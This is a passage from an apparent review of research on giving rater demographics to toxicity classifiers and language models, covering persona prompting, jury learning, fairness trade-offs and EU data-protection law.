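The models described so far predict a single person's rating. Wang and colleagues argue that this hides the value of attributes, since averaging over many raters shrinks the noise but not the differences between groups. They derive this by writing a rating as *p* + ε, where *p* is the expected rating for a given text and rater profile, and ε is the noise, which attributes can't explain.

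Suppose a model predicts the average rating of *n* people. Its error is the difference between its prediction and the average *p*, minus the average of the *n* noise terms. Squaring this gives three terms: the squared error in estimating *p*, the squared average noise, and a product of the two. The product averages out to zero if the noise has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the model's predictions. If the noise terms are also independent with variance σ², their average has a variance of σ²/*n*. This gives

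expected squared error = error in estimating *p* + σ²/*n*

In an invented example, σ² is 0.20 and attributes reduce the first term from 0.05 to 0.04. For one person, the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.24, or by 4%. For the average of ten people, it falls from 0.07 to 0.06, or by 14%. The improvement is 0.01 both times, but it is easier to detect in the average, which has less noise.

Wang and colleagues trained four language models on D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's profile, and a third also had to reason about how the profile might affect the judgement. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive cases, so guessing gives 0.5.

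| Prediction | Measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's label | Balanced accuracy | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Average of a demographic group | Squared error | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Average of all raters | Squared error | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Majority label of all raters | Balanced accuracy | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.686 |

Profiles did not improve predictions for individuals, but they reduced the error in predicting group and population averages. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that they prompted but did not train.

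The formula shows why noise can make a small gain hard to detect, but it does not fully explain these results. The noise is the same with and without profiles, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. Yet the reduction in error was less than 0.02 for groups and between 0.025 and 0.045 for all raters. Differences between groups should also matter less for a population average, since positive and negative shifts partly cancel.

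Another explanation is that profiles make the predictions more varied. A text-only model tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater of a text, so the average of its answers is close to 0 or 1. If 30% of people find a text offensive and the model answers "no" for all of them, the squared error of that average is 0.09. If different profiles lead it to answer "yes" for a fifth of them, the error drops to 0.01, even if they are the wrong people. This would also explain why the majority labels hardly became more accurate.

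Other results fit this account. The models that received profiles but didn't have to reason about them predicted no demographic shift in the vast majority of cases, yet their population averages still improved. Profiles also made the models' direct estimates of public opinion less extreme. Without profiles, the models estimated for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would be offended. With profiles, that share of texts fell to about 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%. Testing the same models with shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on the real profiles.

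### Why the tests disagree

The results are more consistent if we sort the tests by what they predict and what the model without attributes has to work with.

| Prediction | Information without attributes | Effect of adding attributes |
|---|---|---|
| New rating by a known rater | Text only | Often a clear gain, partly because profiles identify people |
| New rating by a known rater | Text plus the rater's ID or past ratings | Little or no gain in most tests |
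| Rating by a new rater | Text only | Little or no gain, except with a weak text model on disputed comments |
| Average of many raters | Text only | Lower squared error, possibly because predictions vary more |

How much attributes can improve predictions depends on how ambiguous the texts are. In an ordinary dataset, most of the pairs used to compute an AUC contain two different comments, which a good text model can usually rank correctly. Attributes are needed only when two people disagree about the same comment, because a text-only model gives both the same score and so can do no better than chance. Cai and Zafarani found that, on such pairs, real attributes gave better predictions than either chance or shuffled attributes.

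Even there, the possible gain is limited. If attributes explain 3% of the disagreement, a model that had learned the group differences perfectly would order only about 60% of these pairs correctly. BERTweet on Cai and Zafarani's split A comes closest to a fair test for someone who has never rated anything, because it combines a strong text model with new raters and disputed comments. In that test, attributes raised the AUC by 0.18 points.

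## Asking language models to judge as a member of a group

In demographic prompting, researchers describe a person in the prompt and ask a language model how that person would judge a text. This needs no training, whereas the models in the previous tests mostly learned from thousands of human ratings. If the method worked, a platform could find out what older or Black readers think of a comment without recruiting any.

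### From a profile to a score

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests. A typical prompt tells the model that it is White and "35 to 39 years old", then asks how offensive it finds a Reddit comment. The prompt lists five answers below the comment, from (A) "not offensive at all" to (E) "very offensive", and ends with an opening bracket, so the model should continue with a letter.

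A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. Occhipinti and colleagues took the probabilities of the five answer letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared them with the share of the group's real raters who chose each answer.

They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the amount of earth that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On a five-point scale, this is

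distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

For example, P₂ is the model's total probability for the two lowest answers, and Q₂ is the share of raters who chose either of them.

In one example, four men rated a comment that criticised male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two chose B and two chose C. Llama 3.1 70B, told that it was a man, gave the five answers probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01.

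| | A | A or B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a man's profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.35. The largest possible distance is 4, so the similarity score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile, the same model scored 0.76 when compared with these men.

Four women also rated the comment. Two chose A, one C and one E, which gives the same average as the men's ratings. Comparing averages would therefore miss how much more the women disagreed with each other. When given a woman's profile, the model put 84% of its probability on A and scored only 0.67.

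The score also depends on the number of raters. If a group splits evenly between two neighbouring answers, a model that predicts this split perfectly scores 1 against a large sample but 0.875 against a single member. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, which lowers the scores for these groups even if the model predicts the spread of their answers as accurately as it does for other groups.

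### Without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. The models rated the offensiveness of POPQUORN's comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets.

Across the three tasks, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The average score was 0.089 higher for White than for Black raters in base models and 0.047 higher in instruction-tuned models, where the gap was about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

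To check whether the number of raters explained the racial gap, the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The gap shrank considerably in base models and reversed in a few of them, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White raters than to Black raters.

The pattern is weaker for offensiveness alone. Nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black raters, with an average gap of 0.023. Nine of the twelve were closest to raters with a high school education or less, rather than to college graduates.

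### With a profile

Adding a profile improved the scores of ten of the eleven base models, and the average gain across all eleven was 0.014. Of the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. Their average change was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

Profiles moved the instruction-tuned models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high school or college education. They moved them away from women and from Black, Asian and graduate-educated raters. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. Most of the harm was on offensiveness:

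| Profile given to instruction-tuned models | Change in score on offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Black | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

Combining attributes did not solve the problem. Across all three tasks, the score rose by 0.009 for White men but fell by 0.019 for Black men and 0.036 for Black women. On politeness, however, no minority profile lowered the score.

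The benefit to majority groups depends on the prompt's wording. In a second version of the prompt, an interviewer asks the model to introduce itself, and the model's reply states the profile in the first person. With this version, profiles lowered the instruction-tuned models' average scores for all sixteen groups, including White raters and men. Base models' scores still improved for every group.

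### Stereotypes or general severity

Occhipinti and colleagues compared how much each profile shifted a model's average rating with how much the real group's ratings differed from those of all raters. They conclude that profiles push models towards a stereotype. The table converts their offensiveness results into points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Real difference from all raters | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
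|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.16 |

The paper's text says that instruction-tuned models' ratings rose for every group, but its table shows that they fell slightly when the profile named White people or men.

Stereotyping cannot fully explain why predictions got worse for Black raters, because the profile moved ratings in the right direction. If a model had started at the correct overall average, its ratings would have been 0.21 points too low for Black raters, and raising them by 0.32 would have left them only 0.11 too high. Predictions got worse because the instruction-tuned models already rated the comments as too offensive, and the profile raised those ratings further.

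The correlations support this explanation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's score fell (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings were too low before a profile was added, so profiles that raised them tended to improve the score. But only five of the eleven profiles shifted politeness ratings in the same direction as the real difference between groups.

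Comparing two profiles with each other removes this general severity. Black raters' real average was 0.28 points above White raters'. By this measure, base models reproduced the racial gap almost exactly, at 0.30 points, and instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half, at 0.42.

However, only 65 of the raters in POPQUORN's offensiveness data are not White. The rough standard error calculated earlier from its regression gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.50 for the real gap between Black and White raters, so a gap of 0.42 could be correct for the wider population. The evidence that models produce a gender gap that real raters don't show is somewhat stronger. Instruction-tuned models rated comments 0.17 points higher when asked to judge as women than as men, which is just outside the interval of −0.16 to 0.13 for real raters.

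Larger models matched human ratings better than smaller ones without a profile, but adding a profile did not help them more than it helped smaller models. The paired comparison suggests that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, since the two models in each pair have the same size and initial training. It does not show which part of instruction tuning is responsible.

### Earlier models

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models from the generation of OpenAI's InstructGPT on seven datasets. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt changed as many as 80% of one model's labels, but seldom made predictions much more accurate. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, InstructGPT matched individual raters' answers 43% of the time without a profile and 44% with one. For OPT-IML, an open model, the figures were 42% and 45%. About half the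 labels in this dataset are "not toxic", so always giving that answer would probably have done better.

Gains were larger when Beck and colleagues combined the answers for several profiles by majority vote. On the news comments from Goyal and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 76% to 79% for InstructGPT and from 58% to 64% for OPT-IML. Beck and colleagues didn't have profiles of the people who rated these comments, so they used profiles of Kumar and colleagues' raters. The improvement therefore can't have come from knowing who rated the comments. Voting over several slightly different prompts may be enough to produce it.

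Paraphrasing the instruction also changed 10% of InstructGPT's answers on the toxicity data, even with the same profile, and removing it changed 40%.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used placebo profiles to separate the effect of demographic facts from the effect of adding any text. The placebo profiles gave GPT-4o and Claude irrelevant details, such as a zodiac sign and a house number. They report that gender, race and age notably influenced the models' answers to the demographic prompts. Comparison with a placebo can show that a model responds to the content of a profile, but not that its judgments match those of the people described.

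Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models how a member of a group, such as "a White person", would rate POPQUORN's comments. They measured the error by comparing each answer with that group's average rating. Naming a White person reduced the error in eight models. Naming a Black person reduced it in three, increased it in three and made no clear difference in the other three. The three models with increased error were the newest (Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5), which fits the later results for instruction-tuned models.

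GPT-3.5 appeared to improve for Black raters, but it gave no valid answer for 71% of the comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 1% when the prompt mentioned no identity. Its apparent gain therefore comes from the 29% of comments it rated.

### Whether models favour White raters by default

Sun and colleagues also found that, when given no demographic profile, most models rated offensiveness more like White raters than like Black raters. GPT-4's average error was 0.22 points larger for Black raters than for White raters. However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

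Part of the conflict comes from how error is measured. In POPQUORN, the averages for Black raters are noisier than those for White raters because they often rest on only one or two ratings per comment. If a model were typically off by 0.8 points from both groups' true averages, the noise estimated earlier for POPQUORN would still make its measured error roughly 0.16 to 0.36 points larger for Black raters. Noise alone could therefore produce a gap as large as GPT-4's.

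Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with individual raters. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets, without giving them profiles. Their measure of agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 apparently means that a model agrees equally with the two demographic groups being compared. These values correspond to odds ratios of no more than about 1.2. Disagreement among the human raters was a far better predictor than demographic group of whether a model would match an individual rater.

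The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN but more with non-White raters on a toxicity dataset rated by international volunteers. However, Brown and colleagues put all non-White raters in one group. In POPQUORN, Black raters gave the highest average ratings and Hispanic raters the lowest, so combining the two groups could hide gaps in opposite directions.

The studies largely agree about POPQUORN but disagree about how far the result generalises. Alipour and colleagues found that models matched White raters better than Black raters across several datasets. They attribute earlier contradictions to studies that each relied on a single, different dataset. Brown and colleagues' result for the international volunteers is an exception to that pattern.

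### Estimating a group's opinion

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can estimate what a group thinks better than a few human raters can. They asked models what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would call a comment toxic. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 nonbinary people had rated each of the 120 comments, giving only their own opinions.

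A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the group's opinion, even when that person belonged to the group.

A model can match the accuracy of four women's averaged answers and still make large errors. If half of all women call a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no is always 50 percentage points away from the true share, and the average of four women's answers is typically off by 25 points.

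A model can also predict women's ratings well without knowing anything about women in particular, because men and women mostly agree about which comments are toxic. Amin and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well models could predict the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment. For women and men, the best correlation between the estimated and real differences was 0.34 for a model, 0.27 for people guessing about their own group and 0.35 for people guessing about the other group. For men and nonbinary people, people guessing about their own group reached 0.31, while several models scored below 0.1. With only 15 nonbinary raters per comment, the measured differences are noisy, which limits how well models or people could do.

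Asking a model to reason first sometimes made its estimates worse. For a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that nonbinary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. The model had applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) got a less favourable result with GPT-5.2. They prompted it with profiles and estimated each age group's average rating across many POPQUORN comments. For people aged 50 and over, the estimate was off by 28 percentage points. Across age groups, the model's confidence intervals contained the real average only 13% of the time.

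These results are compatible because the two studies estimate different things. Amin and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned models' estimates for women had an average bias of 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for the matching base models. On one evenly split comment, a bias of 10 points is small compared with the 25-point error of four raters. Across 120 comments, random errors mostly cancel and the bias remains. One woman's rating per comment would estimate the overall share to within about 5 points, while the model would still be 10 points off.

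### What a model's answer can stand for

The studies differ in which models they tested and what they compared them with.

| Study | Models tested | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | InstructGPT, Flan-T5, OPT-IML and others | Individual and combined labels |
| Sun and colleagues | FLAN models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and others | A group's average for each comment |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Individual ratings |
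| Occhipinti and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3, Qwen 3 | A group's distribution for each text |
| Amin and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and others | Share of a group that calls a comment toxic |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | A group's average across comments |

Only the last two studies cover the GPT-5 generation. Occhipinti and colleagues found uneven effects in models with at most 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may respond to profiles differently.

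All these tests measure what a model associates with a group. They can show that a model is too severe, or that it expects women to be more offended than they are, but they are not evidence of how women themselves judge toxicity. If a model gives different ratings when asked to answer as a man and as a woman, the difference may come from human opinions in its training data, from stereotypes or from later safety training, and it is impossible to tell which from its answers alone.

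Checking a model's estimate for a group therefore still requires raters from that group. Mehrotra and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2's estimates with a small sample of human ratings, including about 26 from people aged 50 and over, and reduced the error for that group from 28 points to 5. If these points are percentages of the rating scale's range, the 26 human ratings alone would have given about as accurate an estimate.

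## Should a toxicity classifier be given rater attributes?

Nobody has rated a new comment yet, so a demographic-aware model can score it only after the platform decides whose judgement to predict. The platform could choose the individual reader, the group that the comment attacks, or a panel with a fixed mix of people. Better prediction can't settle this choice, because the three judgements might differ even if a model predicted each one perfectly.

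Developers can also use rater attributes before deploying a classifier. They can recruit particular raters and train on their labels, or audit the finished classifier by comparing its errors for different groups of raters. In both cases the classifier can remain text-only.

Even a platform that wants to follow one group's view may not need a demographic-aware model. If it decides that comments about Muslims should get the score Muslim readers would give them, the right score depends only on the text. A developer could therefore collect Muslims' ratings of such comments and train an ordinary text-only model on them. A demographic-aware model's main advantage is that it can estimate many groups' views from one existing dataset and show where they differ.

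### How a majority vote can hide a group's view

Suppose a group makes up 12% of raters, and 80% of its members would call a certain comment toxic, compared with 30% of everyone else. A randomly chosen rater would then call it toxic 36% of the time, and a majority of five random raters would do so 25% of the time. If all five came from the group, a majority would call it toxic 94% of the time. Hiring more random raters makes the group's view even less likely to prevail, since a majority of 101 would almost never call the comment toxic.

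Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the group a comment attacks deserves special attention, because its members suffer most of the harm and are likely to have the most relevant experience. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also proposes putting the view of those at risk first.

Following the target group's ratings wouldn't always make a classifier stricter. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings by members of the group under discussion with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A classifier that follows the majority of outsiders can therefore miss real attacks on a group and also remove speech that its members find harmless.

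Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tried to measure who loses protection when some groups supply few moderators. They used data from Kumar and colleagues, whose raters had said whether each comment should be removed. In each simulation, they drew a team of 20 "moderators" from these raters and kept or removed each comment according to one member's recorded answer. They then calculated how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the comments, as rated by each group.

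When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black and LGB people remained less protected than others even when the team's makeup matched the US population's. LGB people had to make up about 40% of the team to get the same reduction as everyone else.

The design may have produced part of this pattern. Each comment had only about five raters, and the moderator was one of them. Chen and Lee don't mention leaving out the moderator's own toxicity rating. If they included it, a woman who removed a comment she found toxic automatically lowered the toxicity that women perceived. This could also explain why a representative team achieved a 27% reduction for Hispanic people but at most 13.5% for Black people. Hispanic raters are so rare in the dataset that many of their ratings would have come from the moderators.

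Chen and Lee also tested majority votes, using a model to estimate how moderators would judge comments they had not rated. This version largely avoids the problem, and groups still gained from having more members on the panel. But the result depends on how well the model estimates the missing votes.

### Predicting what the target group would say

Fleisig and colleagues built a system from two language models. The first lists the groups that a comment may harm. The second predicts the toxicity score that a particular rater would give, based on the comment and a short description of the rater, such as "a 55–64 year old white female who has a bachelor's degree". The description can also include survey answers, for example which social media the rater uses. The system finds the raters who belong to one of the listed groups and predicts their scores.

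They trained the second model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings and tested it on 5,000 other comments. The table shows the average error on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Information besides the text | One person's rating | Average rating of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Demographic attributes | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.41 |

For raters who belonged to the target group, attributes and survey answers together reduced the error in predicting one person's rating from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error in predicting the group's average from 0.76 to 0.59. The system also predicted better how much members of the target group disagree with each other.

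These gains probably overstate how much the model learned about groups. The test comments were new, but most of the raters also appeared in the training data, where a typical rater had about 18 other ratings. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of attributes and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so the model could have learned to identify individuals from their descriptions, as in the tests by Orlikowski and colleagues. Adding an ID number made predictions worse, but that doesn't rule this out, because the model may make poor use of arbitrary numbers, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest.

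Other models received only one fact about the rater. Their error was 0.98 with age and 1.0 with gender or education, compared with 0.88 for the text-only model. Race alone also gave 0.88. A well-trained model can ignore a useless input, so the increase from 0.88 to 1.0 suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The single-attribute results are therefore weak evidence about which attributes matter, and they don't support using age, gender or education alone.

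The first model identified exactly the right target groups for 58% of 100 hand-checked comments, and at least some of the right groups for 81%. Its list of targets also included racists and millennials. Few people would want a platform to ask racists whether a criticism of racism is toxic, so somebody still has to decide which groups' judgments should count more. If a comment accuses one group of hurting another, both groups could also claim to be the target.

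### Letting an operator choose a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave the choice to the person running the classifier. Their system works in four steps.

1. The operator describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
2. The system randomly picks raters from the dataset who fit these descriptions.
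3. A neural network predicts each juror's score. It combines numerical summaries of the comment, the juror's groups and the individual juror, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like.
4. The system averages the twelve scores, repeats the process with other juries of the same make-up, and takes the median result.

Suppose the predicted scores for a comment average 1.5 among Black jurors and 0.8 among white jurors, and the cutoff for "toxic" is 1. A jury of three Black and nine white members averages 0.98, so the comment is not labeled toxic. Replacing one white juror with a Black juror raises the average to 1.03, and the comment is labeled toxic. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment mentions #MeToo.

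Gordon and colleagues used the same ratings as Fleisig and colleagues. They compared jury learning with a standard classifier that gives each comment one score for everybody.

| Raters | Error of standard classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
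| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The error fell for every group, and the gap between Black and Asian raters almost disappeared. But most of the improvement came from information about the individual rater. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so group information accounts for 0.09 of the total improvement of 0.29.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design a jury for an imaginary platform. On average, the 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white people that the original dataset had, and 31.5 times the share of nonbinary people. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten said they had favoured groups that the sample comments attacked.

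The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters. Some of these reversals may be due to the jury system's different model rather than to who sat on the jury. A fairer comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that mirror the original raters.

### Objections and replies

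Rater attributes explain only a few percent of the disagreement over the same text, so critics can reasonably doubt that they are worth using. Group differences matter more for a jury's score, which is an average, than for individual ratings, but they are still small. Given the gap between Black and white raters in POPQUORN, replacing half of an all-white jury of twelve with Black jurors would raise the typical score by only about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. That would change the outcome only for comments close to the cutoff, unless the groups differ much more on a particular subject.

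A second worry is that a model might stereotype, treating "the Black view" or "the view of women" as a single opinion. Both systems address this by predicting individuals' ratings. The jury interface also shows how each juror compares with others in the same group and how often a different jury of the same make-up would reach another verdict. But a platform that acts only on the final verdict discards this information. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from a community, and warn against replacing its members with a model.

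Small groups are harder to protect from error. The jury interface does not fill seats when the dataset has too few suitable people, and prompts the operator to collect more data. But a group that passes this check can still be small. Only about 1% of Kumar and colleagues' raters are nonbinary, so a moderator who gives nonbinary people many of the seats is relying on roughly 170 people, most of whom rated only twenty comments each. Sampling many juries from these people doesn't add new opinions.

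Collecting attributes also puts raters' privacy at risk, since a detailed profile can identify someone even without a name. Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking raters for less information. A model that used only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as one that used the full demographic profile. But answers to harmless-looking questions can still reveal attributes that raters weren't asked about. Jaggi and colleagues used survey answers to guess raters' gender correctly 63% of the time and race 47% of the time, which they consider a privacy risk. The figure for race is hard to interpret because about three-quarters of the raters in this dataset are white, so always guessing "white" would do better unless the researchers balanced the groups first.

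Some raters will refuse to answer demographic questions, and a model can't represent people whose group isn't recorded. The problem was minor in Kumar and colleagues' survey, where only about 5% of raters lacked an answer on race, education, age or sexuality, though people who refuse may still differ from those who answer. It could be much more serious in countries that persecute a minority, because members may be unsafe if they identify themselves, as Fleisig and colleagues point out.

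The objection that operators could choose a jury that suits them is harder to answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could exclude a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Their system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. This helps outsiders see how easily a decision could change, but it could also help an operator find a jury that gives the answer they want.

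They propose that platforms publish the make-up of their juries, let affected people challenge it, and offer a public version of the tool for testing alternatives. These measures would make abuse easier to detect, but only if the platform agrees to them. Fleisig and colleagues reduce the operator's discretion by identifying the target group automatically, partly because operators may not recognise whom a comment attacks. This protects against biased choices in individual cases, but someone still has to write the general rule. Whoever recruits the raters for an ordinary majority vote also influences the result, though less visibly.

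### When attributes make predictions worse

Adding rater attributes can make a model less accurate. When Cai and Zafarani added raters' profiles to the prompts of three language models without further training, AUC on POPQUORN fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. A model's average error can also fall while its error for some groups rises.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found this problem in medicine. They trained a model to screen for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, with and without the patient's age and sex as inputs. The table shows some of the errors on the training data, and the effects were similar on test data.

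| Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

One cause is an overly simple model. Suppose a condition affects young men and older women, but not young women or older men. A model that adds one fixed amount for being young and another for being female cannot represent this pattern. It may reduce total errors by misclassifying one whole group. Toxicity ratings could contain similar patterns, such as the one Maurer and colleagues found for age and politics.

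Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call fair use of group attributes. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model without attributes, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to belong to another group. If the second condition fails, people have a reason to lie about their attributes. In four of six clinical datasets, adding attributes to their standard type of model significantly increased errors for at least one group. They used a lenient significance level of 10%, so a few of these cases may be false alarms.

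A simple remedy is to use the model without attributes for any group where it works better. The same group-by-group comparison would work for a personal toxicity filter that asks users about their age or religion. It fits jury learning less well, because the raters who disclose their attributes are usually not the users who benefit. Jury learning did reduce the error for every group in the table above, but that model was also given each rater's identity, so the result doesn't show whether attributes alone would reduce the error for every group.

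These results bear on an older debate about whether a fair model should ignore group membership. Dwork and colleagues argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that removing a protected attribute does not guarantee fairness, partly because other data can reveal it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk of reoffending. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that methods for equalising accuracy across groups can do so by making predictions worse for the groups that already had good ones.

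Most of this debate concerns the person a model judges, who in moderation is the comment's author, whereas rater attributes describe the people doing the judging. A platform can take account of a rater's race without knowing the author's race or applying different rules to Black and white authors. Gordon and colleagues make a similar distinction between fair outcomes and a fair choice of whose opinions count. A classifier can fail on either one. Even a balanced jury may flag harmless posts in African American English too often, so a platform would have to check the results for authors separately.

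### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender and education are not on the list, but they are still personal data when they relate to an identifiable rater. A developer can use special-category data only under one of the law's exceptions, such as the rater's explicit consent. The attributes most relevant to attacks on racial, religious and sexual minorities are therefore the hardest to collect.

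The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 widened the legal basis for this use, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data for this purpose in exceptional cases, but only if the use is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR.

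Content moderation is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so a toxicity classifier would normally fall outside that part of the rule. But the article also extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The summary lists further safeguards, including strong security, limits on reusing the data, and deletion once the developer has corrected the bias.

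These conditions suit an audit better than a jury system. An auditor can compare errors by raters' race or religion, correct the classifier and then delete the data. Jury learning has to keep raters' attributes so that operators can assemble new juries later. The article's stated purpose also doesn't obviously cover a service that gives readers different scores according to their religion. Developers of jury systems would probably have to rely on consent or another exception in the GDPR.

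The GDPR itself may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on a separate package of amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

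### Alternatives

Developers can pursue many of the same aims without giving rater attributes to the classifier.

| Approach | Where it needs rater attributes | What it can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting raters from target groups | Recruitment | What to remove for everybody |
| Reporting errors by group | Test data | Whether a classifier serves some groups badly |
| Using a person's own past ratings | Nowhere | What to show that person |
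| Filters that users set themselves | Nowhere | What to show that person |

Recruiting raters from target groups is the most direct way to address the problem of majority votes. If a group makes up 12% of a general pool, a developer needs about 42 random raters per comment to get five from that group, but only five if they recruit from it directly. The resulting labels are people's judgements rather than a model's predictions. The developer must still decide which groups to recruit and what to do when they disagree. The benefit may be modest for many comments, since Goyal and colleagues found only small average differences between identity-matched pools and a control pool.

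Reporting errors by group can uncover a problem before anyone commits to a solution. For example, the standard classifier in Gordon and colleagues' test was much less accurate for Black raters than for Asian raters. A high error can mean that the classifier is consistently too lenient or too strict for a group, or only that the group's members disagree with each other. An audit should therefore report whether the classifier's scores are too high or too low on average for each group. *Beyond Consensus* notes that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without saying what a fair result would be.

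An audit should also cover the groups that comments mention, which requires no information about raters. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) explains that classifiers often learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity, and so flag neutral or anti-racist comments. It recommends checking calibration, or whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of toxicity whichever group a comment mentions. If it doesn't, a single cutoff will treat comments about some groups more harshly than comments about others.

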